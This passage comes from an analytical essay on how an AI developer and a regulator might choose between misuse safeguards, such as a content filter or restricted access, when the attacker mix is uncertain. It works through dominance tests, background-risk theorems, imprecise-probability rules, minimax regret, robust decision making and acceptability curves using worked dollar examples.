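The researchers also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 places so that as many as possible find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% claimed in published studies.

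Estimates of risk removed can have the same problem. A second red team can check the bypass probability, but the number of attackers, the attacker mix and the rate of substitution all come from a model. If that model overstates the benefit of one type of safeguard, more red-teaming will not correct the error.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises* recommends methods that use only observed outcomes. If the historical data come from random assignment, an analyst can take the cases where the assignment matched the proposed policy and weight each by how unlikely that match was. The resulting estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), by the same researchers, accounts for this noise by favouring policies whose improvement a later test is likely to confirm. The policies most likely to pass such a test make small changes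 to current practice.

A developer could apply this to safeguards by giving a random half of new accounts a stricter filter and comparing how much confirmed misuse comes from each half. That might work for scams, which are common enough to count. Biological weapons and attacks on power grids are far too rare, so the developer still has to rely on a model and a prior for these harms, which dominate many estimates of risk removed.

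## When is one safeguard better despite the uncertainty?

An analyst who can't tell which case is true can still reject a safeguard if another does better however the uncertainty turns out. Dominance tests check for this. The strictest requires one safeguard to be at least as good as the other in every case. Looser tests settle more comparisons, but each adds an assumption about what the decision-maker wants.

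### At least as good in every case

One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. In the running example, restricted access has a net benefit of $3.5 million a year in both cases, while the filter has a net benefit of $5.6 million in the novice-heavy case and $1.4 million in the skilled-heavy case. To dominate the filter, restricted access would need a net benefit of at least $5.6 million. It removes harm worth $6.5 million, so its annual cost would have to fall from $3 million to $0.9 million. That is a factor of about 3.3, slightly more than the factor of two or three by which vetting costs are probably uncertain.

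Lowering the filter's cost can't make it dominate restricted access, because even a free filter would be worth only $3.4 million in the skilled-heavy case. The filter would dominate only if restricted access cost at least $5.1 million.

The test does rule out buying nothing, whatever the value of q, because either safeguard is worth its cost in both cases.

### Better odds at every level

First-order stochastic dominance compares the odds of reaching each level of net benefit. Let F(x) be an option's cumulative distribution, the probability that its net benefit is x or less. Option A dominates option B if:

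F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x) for every x, and F_A(x) < F_B(x) for some x

So A is at least as likely as B to exceed any given level, and more likely to exceed some. At q = 0.4, the two safeguards compare as follows.

| Net benefit of at least | Filter | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 100% |
| $3 million | 60% | 100% |
| $5 million | 60% | 0% |

Restricted access is more likely than the filter to reach $3 million but less likely to reach $5 million, so the cumulative curves cross and neither safeguard dominates. This holds for every q between 0 and 1. Restricted access yields a guaranteed sum, so it could dominate only by matching the filter's best result, which again requires a cost of $0.9 million or less.

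When both options are risky, the first-order test can rank some pairs that the statewise test can't. Suppose the developer could hire a team to hunt for professional attackers, which costs $2 million a year and stops 82% of skilled attempts and 22% of novice ones. Its net benefit is $1.4 million in the novice-heavy case and $5 million in the skilled-heavy case. The filter doesn't dominate the team statewise, because the team's net benefit is $3.6 million higher in the skilled-heavy case. But at q = 0.4, the filter has a 60% chance of $5.6 million and a 40% chance of $1.4 million, while the team has a 40% chance of $5 million and a 60% chance of $1.4 million, so the filter dominates the team in the first-order sense.

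Everyone who prefers more to less should accept the stochastic dominance test. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2019) defines A as dominating B if the average of φ(A) is at least the average of φ(B) for every increasing function φ. The function φ converts dollars into how much somebody values them, so the definition covers both cautious people and gamblers.

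Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives a further argument for first-order dominance. We can divide the possibilities at q = 0.4 into ten equally likely pieces. The filter yields $5.6 million in six pieces and $1.4 million in four, while the team yields $5 million in four and $1.4 million in six. Rearranging the team's results among the pieces doesn't change their odds, so we can match its four $5 million results with four of the filter's $5.6 million results. The filter is then at least as good in every piece. Anyone who accepts statewise dominance and cares only about the odds of each result must therefore accept first-order dominance. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of how people should choose that violates it. Prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, originally did, and economists replaced it with a revised version largely for that reason.

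The shuffling is valid only if a benefit is worth the same whichever case it arrives in. Suppose the developer loses an extra $5 million from other causes whenever the skilled-heavy case is true. Its total is then $5.6 million or −$3.6 million with the filter, and $1.4 million or zero with the team. The filter no longer dominates, because its worst result is lower than the team's.

### Adding an aversion to risk

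Second-order stochastic dominance requires agreement only among people who dislike risk, who value each extra dollar no more than the one before. To test for it, an analyst adds up the area under each cumulative curve from left to right. A dominates B if A's running total never exceeds B's.

Between $1.4 million and $3.5 million, the filter's curve is at q and restricted access's is at zero, so the filter's total gets ahead by 2.1 × q. Between $3.5 million and $5.6 million, restricted access's curve is at 1 and the filter's is still at q, so restricted access's total catches up by 2.1 × (1 − q). If q is at least 0.5, restricted access's total never overtakes the filter's, so restricted access dominates.

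At q = 0.5, the two safeguards have the same expected net benefit, so restricted access second-order dominates the filter, as a certain sum does any gamble with the same or a lower average. Below 0.5, neither dominates, because the filter has the higher average but a lower worst result. A cautious enough person would still choose restricted access. At q = 0.4, that includes anyone who gives a dollar of shortfall below $3.5 million more than 1.5 times the weight of a dollar of gain above it.

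Almost stochastic dominance lets the curves cross a little. The analyst divides the area where the curves are in the wrong order by the total area between them, and accepts dominance if the result is no more than a limit ε. For first-order dominance by the filter, the wrong-order area is 2.1 × q and the total is 2.1, so the result is q, the probability of the skilled-heavy case. With a limit of 5%, the filter almost dominates only if that probability is 5% or less.

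A safeguard can pass this test even if some people would prefer the alternative. A limit of ε covers only people for whom a dollar at one level of net benefit is never worth more than (1/ε − 1) times a dollar at another, which is 19 times at a 5% limit and 1.5 times at 40%. A developer that one more loss would bankrupt may well fall outside this group. Nothing about the safeguards determines where the limit should be.

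### When everything else is uncertain too

The comparison so far has treated only the safeguard as uncertain. But a developer also faces uncertain revenue and lawsuits, and a regulator also worries about harms that no AI safeguard affects. Tarsney, and independently Pomatto and colleagues, found that this background uncertainty can create first-order dominance where there was none.

Pomatto and colleagues prove that if one option has a higher expected net benefit than another, adding some independent background risk to both makes the first option first-order dominate the second. No background risk can do this for an option with a lower expected net benefit. Given a suitable background risk, everyone who accepts first-order dominance should choose the option with the higher expected net benefit, however cautious they are.

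The reason is easiest to see by choosing a threshold for the developer's total result, including everything else that happens to it. Choosing the filter over restricted access adds $2.1 million with probability 0.6 and takes away $2.1 million with probability 0.4. It lifts the developer over the threshold if the total would otherwise have been up to $2.1 million short and the novice-heavy case is true. It drops the developer below if the total would have been up to $2.1 million above and the skilled-heavy case is true. So the filter gives at least as good odds of reaching the threshold when:

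0.6 × P(total within $2.1 million below it) ≥ 0.4 × P(total within $2.1 million above it)

If the background is spread widely, neighbouring bands are almost equally likely, so the inequality holds at every threshold. It fails only where the distribution rises so steeply that the upper band is more than 1.5 times as likely as the lower one.

The amount of background uncertainty needed depends on the shape of its distribution. A Laplace distribution consists of two exponential curves back to back, and its density changes by a factor of e over every λ million dollars. The upper band is then at most e^(2.1/λ) times as likely as the lower, so the filter dominates if λ is at least 2.1 / ln 1.5, or 5.18. This is a scale of $5.18 million and a standard deviation of $7.3 million. The minimum λ grows as q approaches 0.5 and the filter's average lead shrinks.

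| q | Filter's lead in expected net benefit | Standard deviation of background needed (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1.26 million | $2.1 million |
| 0.4 | $0.42 million | $7.3 million |
| 0.45 | $0.21 million | $14.8 million |
| 0.49 | $0.04 million | $74 million |

Tarsney gives a general sufficient condition for the better option to dominate. It uses the area between the two options' curves where they are in the right order, divided by the area where they are in the wrong order. The better option dominates if this ratio exceeds the largest ratio between background densities at any two points no further apart than the range of the payoffs. For the filter at q = 0.4, the area ratio is 1.5 and the payoffs span $4.2 million, so the condition guarantees dominance only when the background standard deviation is at least $14.6 million, twice what is needed.

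*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact condition for bounded gambles, whose gains and losses have fixed limits. A gamble's riskiness is the number R that solves E[e^(−X/R)] = 1, where X is the gamble's payoff. A background's "exponential size" depends on the steepest proportional rise in its density, and a slower rise means a larger size. Accepting a gamble with a positive average is dominant if R is no more than the exponential size, and no smaller size is enough for every gamble of that riskiness. Restricted access pays a guaranteed sum, so choosing the filter instead is a bounded gamble with a positive average, and its R is $5.18 million.

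These requirements are small compared with the risks people already face. A 50–50 bet to win $550 or lose $500 is dominant when the background risk has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of $7,785. Yet Mu and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, turned that bet down. They think such people judge a small gamble as though it were the only risk they faced. An analyst who picks the safeguard with the certain result may also be ignoring other risks.

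### Tails and long shots

A large background doesn't guarantee that the filter dominates if the background's tails are too thin. Further below the average of a bell curve, the density rises more steeply relative to its height. With a normal background whose standard deviation is $10 million, restricted access gives better odds at every threshold more than about $19 million below average, so the filter doesn't dominate. Widening the bell curve moves that point further below average but doesn't remove it.

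Limited liability can remove the problem for a company, because its owners lose nothing more once it is bankrupt. For a developer that can't fall below zero and expects to end the year with $100 million if it restricts access, the filter would be dominant, by the formula of Mu and colleagues, under a normal background with a standard deviation of at least $23 million. Limited liability doesn't justify a regulator ignoring the worst outcomes.

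Thick tails aren't enough either, although the losses in many cyber records have them. Suppose the developer's only background risk is one loss of at least $100,000 from a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 0.7. Its standard deviation is infinite, but half the time the loss is less than about $270,000. The developer has an 11% chance of ending the year at $1.3 million or less with restricted access, compared with 44% with the filter. The chances differ this much because the background loss is usually too small to hide the difference between the safeguards.

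Adding a small chance of extreme outcomes has a similar weakness. Pomatto and colleagues describe a background that is drawn from a bell curve about 99% of the time and from a distribution with thicker tails otherwise. For a bet that wins $12 or loses $10, accepting dominates rejecting when this background has a standard deviation of $3,525. With a Laplace background, a standard deviation of about $85 is enough.

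Which tail matters depends on which option is meant to dominate. If q were 0.6, restricted access would have the higher average, but it could dominate only if the background density didn't fall too steeply on the right. Mu and colleagues therefore require thick tails on both sides when both options are risky. If a regulator counts only harm, the background can't have a thick right tail, because harm can't be less than zero. In a year without other harm, the filter's best result is $5.6 million against $3.5 million for restricted access, so restricted access can't first-order dominate even at q = 0.9.

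Pomatto and colleagues also construct a single background that works for every pair of options whose results lie in a given range and whose averages differ by at least a given amount. For results between $1.4 million and $5.6 million and a difference of at least $0.42 million, its standard deviation is no more than $315 million. That limit is about forty times the standard deviation the filter needs under a Laplace background, because this background has to work for every pair at once.

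An advantage that rests on a tiny probability needs far more background uncertainty to make an option dominant. Tarsney compares doing nothing with a gamble that costs one life with probability 0.5 and saves two with probability p, where the background follows a Laplace distribution with a 95% interval of 500 lives either way. The gamble is better on average if p is above 0.25 and dominant if p is above about 0.252. If the possible gain is 2,000 lives, the gamble is better on average above 0.00025 but dominant only above about 0.0030, twelve times higher.

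The same applies to safeguards against rare catastrophes. Suppose one safeguard has a guaranteed net benefit of $500,000 and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a $100 billion loss, worth $1 million on average. The second is better by $500,000 on average, close to the filter's lead at q = 0.4. But it dominates only if the Laplace background has a standard deviation of about $89 billion, 12,000 times what the filter requires. A government that counts how the whole economy fares might face that much uncertainty, but very few companies do.

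Tarsney considers this an advantage of the theory because it lets people turn down long shots that expected value would require them to take. Tarsney also proposes that an option is permissible whenever no other option first-order dominates it. On that view, a developer with little background uncertainty may choose either safeguard at q = 0.4.

### Do the theorems apply to AI misuse?

The required size of the uncertainty is probably the easiest of the theorems' conditions to meet. A leading developer's annual results are surely uncertain by more than $7.3 million, and a regulator's concerns are wider still. The required thick tails are plausible too. Tarsney points out that when an analyst is unsure which distribution is right, the combined forecast has the thickest tail among them, so any belief in a thick-tailed model is enough to make the forecast thick-tailed.

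Independence is much harder to satisfy. Tarsney's background must not depend on which option the decision-maker chooses, or on how well that option turns out. Both requirements look doubtful for misuse.

The filter does badly in the skilled-heavy case, where skilled attackers probably also do more damage by other means. Suppose other losses are D higher in that case than in the novice-heavy one. With a Laplace background, the filter then dominates only if λ is at least (D + 2.1) / ln 1.5, in millions of dollars. If D is $10 million, the required standard deviation rises from $7.3 million to $42 million.

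A larger background could still make up for a fixed difference, but it may never do so if D grows with the background. Once other losses in the skilled-heavy case are higher by more than about 0.29 standard deviations, no amount of background uncertainty makes the filter dominant at q = 0.4. That is a modest shift, and if skilled attackers cause four times as much harm as novices through one company's model, they have probably raised the losses from everything else noticeably.

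The background can also depend on the safeguard. If blocked attackers move to a rival's model, the harm they do there is part of the regulator's background, unless the analyst has already subtracted it as substitution. Even then, if rivals tighten or loosen their own vetting in response to one company's scheme, part of the scheme's effect will remain in the background.

The theorems support choosing by expected net benefit when a safeguard's stakes are small and its success has little to do with other outcomes, as might be true of a spam filter. In the choice between the filter and restricted access, the dependence on skilled attackers is probably strong enough that a cautious regulator could still reasonably prefer restricted access at q = 0.4.

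### How many safeguards does a test eliminate?

Suppose a developer has ten safeguards and two equally likely cases. Each safeguard's net benefit in each case is drawn independently, with every value between zero and $10 million equally likely. The average number of safeguards that no other safeguard dominates can be calculated exactly.

| Test | Safeguards left out of ten |
|---|---|
| Statewise dominance | 2.9 |
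| First-order dominance | 2.1 |
| Second-order dominance | 1.2 |

The statewise test weakens quickly as the analyst adds cases, because a safeguard survives if it beats each rival in at least one case. The test leaves an average of 5.1 safeguards with three cases and 6.9 with four.

If some real safeguards are simply better built than others, they will be better in most cases, and the tests will eliminate more options than they do among randomly drawn safeguards. The tests will eliminate fewer if the safeguards cost about the same and trade strength against novices for strength against professionals, as in the running example. There, the developer can buy nothing, either safeguard alone, or both. Buying both has a net benefit of $4.16 million in the novice-heavy case and $2.69 million in the skilled-heavy case. At q = 0.4, all three tests eliminate only the option of buying nothing. At q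 = 0.5 and above, second-order dominance eliminates everything except restricted access.

The tests don't rule out buying both at q = 0.4, even though no value of q gives it the highest expected net benefit. It would be the best choice for someone who placed no value on benefits beyond $4.16 million, and the tests have to account for such preferences.

### What a dominance test takes for granted

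Even ruling out buying nothing depends on which cases the analyst includes. Neither safeguard is worth its price under the switching account, so if the analyst adds that account as a third case, statewise dominance no longer rules out buying nothing.

The tests also require every outcome to be on one scale, so people who put different dollar values on a unit of risk can disagree about dominance. At the developer's limit of $100,000 per unit, neither safeguard statewise dominates the other. At a regulator's value of $30,000, the filter gains $0.28 million in the novice-heavy case and loses $0.98 million in the skilled-heavy case, while restricted access loses $1.05 million in both. The filter therefore dominates at $30,000, as it does at any value below about $32,258.

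The $3.5 million for restricted access is certain only as an average. In any one year, the safeguard might stop nothing or prevent a disaster. Someone who cares about the harm that actually happens has to compare the full distributions of harm, and in that comparison neither safeguard has a certain result.

The first-order and second-order tests need an agreed probability for each case. If the parties can agree only that q is between 0.3 and 0.6, restricted access second-order dominates the filter at the upper end, but neither safeguard dominates at the lower end.

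## How can one choose when no safeguard dominates?

Suppose the developer and its regulator agree only that q, the probability of the skilled-heavy case, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. In millions of dollars, the filter's expected net benefit is 5.6 − 4.2q and that of restricted access is 3.5, so the filter's lead is:

lead = 2.1 − 4.2q

The lead ranges from +$0.84 million at q = 0.3 to −$0.84 million at q = 0.7. Further calculation won't settle the choice, because the parties have no agreed reason to favour either end of the range.

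### Probabilities as a set

Standard decision theory requires a single value of q. Imprecise probability theory instead represents an opinion as a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. In this case, each member uses one value of q between 0.3 and 0.7 to calculate expected net benefit. If every member prefers the same safeguard, the parties can buy it without agreeing on q.

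The usual motivating example is Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the opposite. Both can make sense if beliefs are represented by a committee whose members all put the chance of red at one-third but put the chance of blue anywhere from zero to two-thirds, because people may dislike betting on unknown odds. The encyclopedia also reports a rival explanation, that people suspect anyone offering a bet of having an advantage. It also describes experiments in which the pattern was rarer than usually supposed.

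When evidence arrives, each member updates separately. If the developer finds that skilled attackers carried out six of ten representative incidents, every member's odds on the skilled-heavy case rise sixteenfold. The range for q moves from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.87–0.97, and all members now prefer restricted access. But a committee that starts with every value from 0 to 1 will still have the full range afterwards, however many incidents the developer investigates. That range represents total ignorance, so the parties should avoid it if they know anything about q.

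### Incomparable or equally good?

When the committee disagrees, the safeguards are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to either would make it the better purchase. Suppose the filter's supplier cuts its price by $100,000. The filter's lead would then range from +$0.94 million to −$0.74 million, and members who put q above about 0.52 would still prefer restricted access. Some members would prefer restricted access until the price cut reached $840,000, or 42%.

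Some economists and philosophers object that there is no real difference between judging two safeguards equally good and being undecided between them, because a developer has to buy something and its purchase shows what it prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies by imagining that one safeguard becomes slightly cheaper. A developer that thought the two equally good would then buy the cheaper one, while an undecided developer might reasonably ignore the discount.

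### What each rule chooses

Maximality and E-admissibility are two of several rules that extend expected value to a set of probability functions, and both give a shortlist. Under maximality, the developer drops an option only if a single rival has a higher expected value under every function in the set. Under E-admissibility, the developer keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one function. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes that both rules amount to maximising expected value when the set contains one function.

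Maximality and E-admissibility both keep the filter, which is best when q is below 0.5, and restricted access, which is best above 0.5. They give different results if the developer can also buy the two safeguards together, for a net benefit of $4.16 million in the novice-heavy case and $2.69 million in the skilled-heavy case. The combination beats the filter when q is above 0.53 and beats restricted access when q is below 0.45. Maximality keeps the combination because neither safeguard alone beats it at every value of q. E-admissibility drops it because, at each value of q, at least one of the single safeguards is better.

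Troffaes (2018) shows the same gap in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* with a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails, another pays 4 for tails and nothing for heads, and a third pays 2.35 either way. The third bet never has the highest expected payoff, whatever the chance of heads, but neither of the others beats it over the whole range. A worst-case rule chooses the third bet.

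That rule, often called Γ-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The filter's lowest is $2.66 million, at q = 0.7, so the developer buys restricted access, whose lowest is $3.5 million. How well the filter might do at q = 0.3 does not affect the choice. If the filter stopped every novice attempt, it would lead by $1.46 million at q = 0.3 and trail by only $0.46 million at q = 0.7, but the developer would still buy restricted access. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, such worst-case rules often lead to overly conservative choices.

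The rule can also favor buying no safeguard, which few would call cautious. This happens because a safeguard's worst case is often the one in which it is useless. If the developer adds the switching account of misuse, in which most blocked novices move to other tools, as a third case and assigns no probabilities, the filter's worst result is a loss of $0.92 million relative to buying nothing, and that of restricted access is a loss of $1.31 million. The rule therefore favors buying nothing.

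Minimax regret avoids that result. An option's regret in a given case is how far it falls short of the best option in that case, and the rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Using no safeguard has a regret of $5.6 million in the novice-heavy case. The filter and restricted access tie because each has a maximum regret of $2.1 million, which occurs in the skilled-heavy case for the filter and in the novice-heavy case for restricted access.

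A small change in the estimates breaks the tie. If 36% of attempts got past restricted access instead of 35%, the largest regret for restricted access would rise to $2.2 million and the filter's would fall to $2.0 million. No red team could measure a bypass probability that precisely. With two options and two cases, minimax regret always gives the same answer as assuming that the cases are equally likely, so the tie in minimax regret is the same as the tie in expected value at q = 0.5.

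| Rule | Filter or restricted access | If the developer can also buy both |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Keeps both options | Keeps all three options |
| E-admissibility | Keeps both options | Drops buying both |
| Highest worst expected value | Restricted access | Restricted access |
| Minimax regret | Tie | Buying both (largest regret $1.44 million) |

Under minimax regret, an option the developer rejects can also change which of the others it buys. Suppose the filter costs $50,000 less, which breaks the tie in its favour. The developer then considers hiring the team described earlier, which hunts professional attackers. The team's net benefit is $1.4 million in the novice-heavy case and $5 million in the skilled-heavy case.

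| Option | Largest regret without the team on the list | Largest regret with the team on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at $1.95 million | $2.05 million | $3.55 million |
| Restricted access | $2.15 million | $2.15 million |
| Team | – | $4.25 million |

The developer now buys restricted access, although it has learned nothing new about either safeguard and doesn't hire the team. Multi-criteria scoring is known for the same kind of rank reversal, but ranking by cost per unit avoids it. A defender of the rule could say that the team shows how much better the developer might have done in the skilled-heavy case. But somebody who wanted restricted access could get it by proposing a team that nobody meant to hire, so the parties should fix the list of options before they calculate any regrets.

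### Robust decision making

These rules take the options as given. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND, the main task is to improve them. Lempert and Popper look for near-term actions that do "a reasonable job" of meeting the decision-maker's goals in a very wide range of futures, compared with the alternatives. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle, which would work as follows for the two safeguards.

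1. The parties structure the decision by agreeing on the plans, the uncertain inputs and a test of acceptable performance. Here the plans are the filter and restricted access, and a plan passes if its net benefit is at least $1 million a year.
2. Analysts run every plan through many cases. Suppose they try nine values for the skilled share of harm, from 10% to 90%, and eight for substitution, from zero to 70%, the same for both groups of attackers. That makes 72 futures.
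3. They search the results for the conditions in which each plan fails. Restricted access fails whenever substitution is 40% or more, whatever the mix of attackers. The filter survives substitution of 60% if at least 80% of the harm comes from novices, but with a skilled share of 70% it fails once substitution reaches 30%, and with a share of 90% it always fails.
4. They weigh the trade-offs, revise the plans to deal with the failures, and start again.

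The filter passes in 40 of the 72 futures and restricted access in 36. The search in step 3 suggests beginning with restricted access and switching to the filter if substitution reaches 40%. If the developer can detect substitution early and switch at little cost, this revised plan passes in 47 futures, including every one in which either safeguard passes alone. In the other 25 futures, no choice between these two safeguards is good enough. Most of those involve heavy substitution, so the developer might look for a way to reduce it, such as persuading rivals to tighten their own access.

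The counts, like the shares in Commey's model of AI release, are not probabilities. If the analysts had stopped at 40% substitution, restricted access would have passed in 36 of 45 futures and the filter in 34, which reverses the order. Ranking plans by these counts treats every future on the list as equally likely. The list of conditions in step 3 is more reliable, because adding futures to the grid doesn't change where a plan fails. In practice, according to Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*, analysts test plans against thousands or millions of futures and use statistical methods to find what the failures have in common.

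Water managers in the seven states of the Colorado River Basin have used the method to find where their supply plans were vulnerable. Rennels and colleagues applied it more simply in a climate study. They found the best policy under each of their 100 models, then tested all 100 policies under every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret kept peak warming between 1.8 and 2.6°C, depending on the model, while other policies allowed as much as 5°C.

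That policy cuts emissions quickly because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The result didn't depend much on using the worst case, since ranking the policies by average regret gave nearly the same path until 2050. It did depend on which models were included. The largest regrets came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, so a critic who found those models implausible would have grounds to reject the conclusion. The study also leaves out the revision step, since its policies stay the same even if policymakers learn which model is right.

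The method has been proposed for AI policy more often than it has been used. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, tested policies on automation across thousands of futures, but he was studying how to keep growth high and limit inequality. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends the method for AI companies' safety policies, which he thinks assume too readily that prevention will work. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends it to governments choosing which emergency capabilities to build, and suggests favoring those that are valuable across many possible futures or offer low-cost protection against the most severe ones. A post called *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* makes a similar case and points to existing software for generating the scenarios. The method would be easier to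 apply to a misuse safeguard than to most of these subjects, because a developer can already use a handful of inputs to calculate how much risk the safeguard removes.

### Should the parties just settle on a number?

Some philosophers would tell the parties to stop using a range of probabilities. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person has a single probability for every claim. He imagines two bets on a claim H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know that someone will offer you A and then immediately offer you B.

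Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Suppose your probability for H runs from 10% to 80%. Bet A's expected value then ranges from +$12.50 to −$5, and bet B's from −$7.50 to +$10, so maximality and E-admissibility allow you to refuse A and then refuse B, giving up the certain $5. Someone with a single probability for H never refuses both, because refusing A makes sense only if that probability is at least 60%, and refusing B only if it is at most 40%.

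Elga considers several repairs. One is to bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%. He objects that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it would be strange for it to support exact betting odds. The same objection applies to minimax regret here, because with two safeguards and a range of q, choosing the one with the smaller maximum shortfall in expected value is the same as using the middle of the range. Another repair is to treat refusing A as a commitment to accept B. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. B's payoffs are the same for her whether she refused A or never heard of it, so he sees no reason why she should have to accept B in one situation and not in the other.

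A developer can lose money in much the same way. Suppose it buys the filter. A new head of security, who puts q at 0.7, then replaces the filter with restricted access. Her successor puts q at 0.3 and goes back to the filter, which now costs $100,000 more. Maximality permits both switches, even though they leave the developer with its original safeguard at a higher price.

Elga has since corrected part of the argument, accepting in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that it does not work against the worst-case rule. Someone who follows that rule and has no idea how likely H is can foresee that if she accepts A, she will also accept B, because that makes the $5 certain. She can also foresee that if she refuses A, she will refuse B and gain nothing. So she accepts A. But Elga adds that the same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which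 is awkward for a developer that commissions tests.

Other philosophers reject the argument more broadly. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think its assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that handles the two bets, then presents a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any two goods that resist comparison cause trouble in sequences of choices, yet few people conclude that all goods are comparable.

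For safeguards, the most useful reply to Elga comes from his own paper, which explicitly allows two rational people with the same evidence to hold different probabilities, as long as each person's probability is exact. A developer with q = 0.35 and a regulator with q = 0.6 both meet his requirement, yet they disagree about which safeguard to buy. So even if each person must have a single probability, that doesn't solve the problem for a group.

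The other objection to robust rules is that they are pessimistic without saying so. A developer that follows the worst-case rule chooses between the filter and restricted access as if q were 0.7. An advocate of precise probabilities will say that if the developer believes q is 0.7, it should state that figure and defend it. But following the rule involves no such belief. Suppose restricted access cost $3.5 million a year, for a net benefit of $3 million. The developer would still choose it over the filter, whose worst expected value is $2.66 million, and over the team that hunts professionals, whose worst is $2.48 million. A developer that maximised expected value would prefer restricted access to the filter only if q were above 0.62, and to the team only if q were below 0.44, so no single value of q could account for both preferences.

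That shows the worst-case rule doesn't hide a belief, but the rule is still pessimistic. Any rule that picks one answer from an unsettled range adds something the evidence didn't supply. The worst-case rule adds extreme caution. Minimax regret adds equal weights, and its ranking can depend on which other options are on the list. An organisation may want that caution, just as it may dislike risk, but it should say that this is a preference so that others can dispute it.

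### Buying one anyway

A developer with two incomparable safeguards can choose on other grounds. Isaac Levi, one of the philosophers Elga criticises, proposes keeping the options that are best for some probability in the set, then applying a further test that reflects the decision-maker's values. The test could compare worst expected values, which favours restricted access. It could also consider something the calculation left out, such as how easily a regulator can audit the safeguard or how evenly the burden falls on honest users. Anything already included in a safeguard's cost shouldn't count again.

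Combining the safeguards also limits regret. Buying both never has the highest expected value, but the shortfall is moderate, at $0.62 million compared with the filter if q is 0.3 and $0.37 million compared with restricted access if q is 0.7. A cheaper combination is to use each safeguard for half of the model's functions. If costs and harm divide evenly, the largest regret is $1.05 million in either case, half that of one safeguard alone. Dividing customers at random wouldn't work, since an attacker rejected by the vetting scheme could open a second account and face only the filter. Dividing by subject, such as restricting access to cyber functions and using the filter for biology, is safer because an attacker who wants to break into a network gains little from a model that will discuss cell cultures.

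The developer can also buy one safeguard now and keep the other as an option. It could run the filter while it hires reviewers and builds a vetting scheme, then switch if a condition that the parties agreed on in advance is met. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* calls such conditions signposts. By net benefit, the two safeguards break even when skilled attackers cause half of the harm, so evidence that they cause more than half would be a reasonable signpost. Mengesha would have companies file such "if-then" plans with a public registry, giving the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. A filed plan also guards against an expensive switch from the filter to restricted access and back, because a new head of security with a different opinion about q would still have to show that the signpost had been passed.

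## How should an uncertain ranking be reported?

A developer has to explain its ranking of safeguards to people who didn't do the calculation, such as its board or a regulator. If it reports only that the filter came first, they can't tell whether the filter ranks first in nearly every plausible case or in barely half of them. The usual remedy is to also report the probability that it ranks first. Health economists have done this for about thirty years and have found that the probability can easily mislead people.

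### The share of draws that a safeguard wins

An option's probability of best is the share of simulation rounds in which it has the highest net benefit. In the running example, only the attacker mix is uncertain. At q = 0.4, about 6,000 of 10,000 rounds fall in the novice-heavy case, where the filter has the highest net benefit, so its probability of best is about 60%.

That figure assumes a price of $100,000 per unit of risk removed, and another decision-maker may have a different price or none in mind. An acceptability curve plots the probability that an option is best against the price. Van Hout, Al, Gordon and Rutten introduced it in a 1994 paper that Al (2001) reprints in *Evaluating health care technologies*. They used data from a small trial of anakinra, a drug for sepsis, to compare 25 patients on a high dose with 25 on a placebo. The drug group cost 1,380 guilders more per patient,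 excluding the drug, which had no price yet. Its survival rate was 28 percentage points higher, so each extra life saved cost 4,928 guilders. With so few patients, that ratio was very uncertain. On the curve, the probability that anakinra was worth buying was about 40% for a decision-maker who would pay nothing to save a life, and 95% for one who would pay 42,000 guilders.

When the researchers in the same trial counted patients discharged alive instead, the curve never reached 95% at any price, because there was a sizeable chance that anakinra reduced discharges. Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, warn against expecting every curve to climb from 0 to 1. In a comparison of two options, each option's curve starts at the probability that it is cheaper and ends at the probability that it does more good. In between, the curve can rise, fall or do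 both.

### The curve and the frontier for the two safeguards

Below $32,258 per unit, the filter dominates restricted access, so it is certain to be the better option. Above that price, it is better only in the novice-heavy case, so its curve against restricted access drops to 60% and stays there at all higher prices.

A reader who looks only at the curve will wrongly conclude that the filter is the better choice at every price. For decisions with several options, Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, proposed a second line, the acceptability frontier. It marks the option with the highest expected net benefit at each price and shows that option's probability of being best. The table below gives both for the example, with buying nothing as a third option.

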